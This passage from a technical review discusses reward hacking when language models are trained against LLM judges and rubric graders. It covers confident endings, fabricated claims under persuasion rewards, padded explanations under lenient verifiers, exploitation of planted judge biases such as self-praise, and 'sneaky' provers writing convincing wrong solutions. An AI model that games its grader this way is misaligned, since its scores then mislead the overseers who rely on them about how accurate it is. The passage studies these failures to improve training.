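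$$\text{gate: } p\,\lambda\,\Delta s \qquad\qquad \text{sum: } \lambda\,\Delta s$$

The gate weakens the model's incentive to please the judge, but removes it only on problems the model never solves. If the model could recognize its own errors, the reward would neither encourage nor discourage a confident ending on its wrong answers.

The ending can raise the average reward even if it makes the model less accurate. If it lowers accuracy from 60% to 50%, the average reward still rises from 0.90 to 0.95 under the floor form and from 0.30 to 0.45 under the product. With λ = 0.1, the floor form's average falls from 0.63 to 0.55, so a smaller bonus protects accuracy better. Li, Woo and colleagues' theorem in favour of gating doesn't cover this case because it assumes that real attempts earn both rewards as often as shortcuts do.

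Without a reward for correctness, nothing restrains the incentive to persuade. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models rewarded only for persuading a stubborn listener went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps.

### Which habits spread to new questions

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested what a model carries over from its grader to questions it never trained on. In 814 runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. In the runs with a judge, the judge alone decided which answers to accept, with no correctness gate.

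Success with individual wrong answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted the wrong answers of the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The form of an answer did carry over. When the grader favoured long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This supports the transfer argument, because a model can use a confident ending, like a long answer, on any problem.

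Answering in a form the judge rewards can also improve accuracy. With OLMo-2-13B as the judge, Llama began answering one set of questions in full sentences and correctly answered a third of those it had previously missed. Some of that gain may come from the scoring, which accepts an answer that contains the reference phrase.

The study also indicates how well models recognize their own mistakes. Yue and Vance looked at questions on which at least 20 of 32 samples from the untrained model agreed on a wrong answer. After training, the models said "I don't know" to between 24% and 45% of these questions and answered the rest, although that response would have earned half a point.

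A judge's errors about correct answers can also spread to the model it trains. With a strict threshold, Qwen3.5-9B rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. On new questions, the Llama model it trained then said "I don't know" to 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. A product gate would not prevent this, because it would still give a rejected correct answer zero, while the floor form would give it 1.

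In Li, Woo and colleagues' experiment, rewarding brevity only on correct answers also made many wrong answers short, so a style can spread to answers that earn no credit even under an actual gate. But brevity is easier to copy than good reasoning, and Yue and Vance's tasks required only short answers, so the kind of reasoning a judge prefers could spread differently.

### When the habit reduces errors

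Some habits earn higher judge scores because they prevent mistakes. A model that substitutes its answer back into the equation may find an error in time to correct it. Under a gate, the habit then increases reward by producing more correct answers and by raising the judge's scores on them.

Even a useful habit, such as checking work, can make the remaining errors more persuasive. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and checks its work in 60% of its correct responses and 20% of its wrong ones. About 8% of all its responses are wrong but include a check, and a response with a check is right 82% of the time. If training makes the model check every response and raises its accuracy to 70%, then 30% of all its responses are wrong but include a check, and a response with a check is right only 70% of the time.

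PAPO is an ambiguous case of a model learning to please the judge. On OlympiadBench problems that both models solved, Tan and colleagues found explicit verification steps in 47.7% of the PAPO model's responses, compared with 22.7% for the model trained on correctness alone. The PAPO model's responses also grew longer as its accuracy improved.

Some of these checks are genuine. Both models solved log₂(log₂(2x−2)) = 2 and found x = 9, but only the PAPO model substituted 9 into the equation and confirmed the result. On a problem about pairs of positive integers, the correctness-only model rejected a valid pair for a reason it made up, while the PAPO model tested all twelve candidates and counted correctly.

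The two percentages cover only problems that both models solved, so they don't measure how often wrong answers include a check. If each model's wrong answers included checks as often as its correct ones, about 23% of the PAPO model's responses would be wrong and include a check, compared with 12% for the other model, even though the PAPO model is five points more accurate.

Before training, the judge didn't seem to over-reward verification phrases. On correct answers, it gave responses with these phrases an average score of 0.88 and those without them 0.84, while human graders gave 0.86 and 0.83. The judge was less reliable on wrong answers, where its agreement with human graders works out to about 84.5%, ten points lower than on correct ones.

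*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* more clearly supports the idea that rewarded habits reduce reasoning errors, although its training used only a rubric score, without a gate. Among solutions with correct answers, cases of unverified assumptions fell from 213 to 167 and Miracle Steps from 175 to 50. These counts don't show whether wrong answers became rarer. The rubric-trained model also wrote longer solutions. The researchers argue that it wasn't just padding them, because longer responses were less likely to be correct (a correlation of −0.24). But harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so the correlation doesn't show whether the extra text helped.

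### How to test for transfer

A direct test would use the rubric judge to score a model's wrong answers before and after gated training, and compare them with the wrong answers of a model trained for the same number of steps on correctness alone. If the style learned on correct answers carries over to wrong ones, the gated model's wrong answers should score higher.

The comparison should use problems that all the models get wrong. As a model improves, its remaining failures are on harder problems, which could change the average score on wrong answers even if the model's manner stayed the same. The graders should include a judge that wasn't used in training and people with limited time. Scores may also rise more for correct answers than for wrong ones, so the test should measure how often a grader prefers a correct response to a wrong one on the same problem.

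To test whether the model has learned to check its work, researchers could plant an error in a partly written solution and let the model continue. If it has, it should find the error more often than the correctness-only model. If it has learned only the wording of a check, it will confirm the wrong result.

### Lenient and strict judges

A judge can also mislead a model whose answers are all correct, and a gate doesn't prevent this. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which a program can score a model's reasons exactly. A four-billion-parameter model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, and cites the features that determined the decision. Each request has ten features, and the program covers all 124,416 possible requests and finds every minimal set of features that guarantees the decision.

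The true score combines precision P, the share of cited features that matter, with recall R, the share of a sufficient set that the explanation cites:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If only three features matter and the model cites those three plus five others, P is 3/8, R is 1 and the true score is about 0.55. A lenient judge that checks only whether the cited features guarantee the decision would give this padded explanation full marks.

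The researchers trained the model for 150 steps on the exact score and on deliberately degraded versions of it. The untrained model's true score was 0.731. Where a cell has two figures, they come from runs with different random seeds.

| Score used in training | Final true score | Features cited, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Lenient: whether cited features suffice | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |
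| Lenient: recall only | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Random errors, 5% per feature | 0.821 | 4.7 to 3.8 |
| Random errors, 15% per feature | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 |
| Random errors, 30% per feature | 0.641 | 5.1 to 4.5 |
| Policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 to 3.3, 4.1 to 4.5 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |
| Decision only | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |

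The model learned to pad its explanations under both lenient scores. The policy with a missing rule gave scores that were much too low, but did no clear harm because it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and GRPO-style training depends more on the ranking than on the scores' absolute level. The language-model judge also ranked explanations well and was slightly strict on average.

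Arunkumar and colleagues describe random errors as diluting the signal, but with 30% errors the model ended up as low as it did with the first lenient score. They argue that leniency does more damage relative to how often the judge prefers the worse of two explanations. The ratio was 2.3 in the original set-up and 3.2 in a second implementation, though the size of the second is uncertain because its interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

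The first lenient score also lowered the true score in all ten runs of the second implementation, though by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.22. The finding that a language-model judge did no harm comes from a single run.

The reward included a fixed penalty for a wrong decision but no correctness gate. A gate would probably have made little difference, because decisions were nearly always right in the decision-only run, where 137 of 150 steps gave no training signal. The padding therefore appears to have developed mainly on correct answers, which the judge would still score under a gate. The model also padded its explanations on real policies it had never seen. These padded explanations cited nearly every feature, yet had the highest average F₁ of any version tested.

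### Biases that accompany success

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see how soon a model would exploit them. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature, such as particular words, a set format, a blessing or self-praise. CHERRL does not gate this reward on whether the answer is correct.

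They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on instruction-following and medical prompts. In six of the eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the combined reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. The table shows when this began in each of the six. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps. The last two columns give scores on a related benchmark.

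| Task and rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began | Score with the bonus | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Medical, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
| Medical, particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
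| Medical, blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |

The model generally found a bias sooner when the feature it favoured already accompanied success. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the behaviour that solves the task. Self-praise took the longest to appear but did the most damage.

A gate would leave this route open. It would give the bonus only to successful responses, which should slow the model's discovery of features that appear mostly in failed ones. But the model would still regularly get the bonus for a feature that accompanies success, and nothing in the reward would stop it from later using that feature in failed responses too.

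### Higher rubric scores with worse facts

Mahmoud and colleagues studied errors that judges make without any planted bias. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific prompts with the rubric score as the only reward and no correctness gate. The weaker training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with their panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on about 92% of both.

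Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria, by rubric weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The stronger judge greatly reduced exploitation but didn't end it. Training a larger model didn't solve the problem either. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical prompts, the rejected share also rose by about 25 points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

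Better grading also couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. The panel compared the original model with the medical model trained using the stronger judge. When it had the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

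The rubrics put about 90% of their weight on including something and less than 9% on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, responses became nearly three times as long and contained more incorrect claims. The evidence linking these changes to the rubric weights is correlational and comes from only one trained model per configuration.

A correctness gate could miss this kind of decline. If the checker tests only the final diagnosis, the model can add false statements to the explanation and still pass. Those statements would lower its score only if the judge detected them and the rubric penalized them.

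### Training the judge on persuasive wrong answers

Kirchner and colleagues dealt with persuasive wrong answers in 2024 by training the judge as well as the model. They adapted the prover-verifier game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large model wrote correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. Before each round, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the small judge on solutions that included those from earlier rounds, so it was trained on wrong answers written to pass as correct.

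Their preferred reward treats correct and wrong answers differently even when both are convincing. If v is a solution's judge score minus the average for that problem and role, the reward in the helpful role is

$$R = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } v > 0 \text{ and the answer is correct} \\ -v & \text{if } v > 0 \text{ and the answer is wrong} \\ -1 & \text{if } v \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Among wrong answers with above-average scores, the more convincing ones are penalized more, which a hard gate doesn't do. But the incentive reverses near the average, where a wrong answer with v = 0.3 gets only −0.3 while an unconvincing one gets −1. A convincing wrong answer does worse than an unconvincing one only when v exceeds 1.

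In each round, the sneaky role eventually wrote wrong solutions that the judge scored as highly as the helpful role's correct ones. This took more training steps in later rounds, which suggests that the judge had become harder to fool. The helpful role's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because both roles used the same weights and training in one affected the model's behaviour in the other.

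In later rounds, people with 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful role's work more accurately but the sneaky role's work less accurately, although the researchers say this pilot study had design flaws. Training on correctness alone, without the judge, gave the highest accuracy but made solutions harder for people to check.

Models can still learn to exploit the mistaken approvals of judges that have no reference answer, as in the 2026 studies by Zhou and by Wang that Yue and Vance cite. VARL's discriminator also trains alongside the model, but unlike Kirchner and colleagues' judge, which trained directly on wrong answers, it does not train on the wrong answers that the checker catches.
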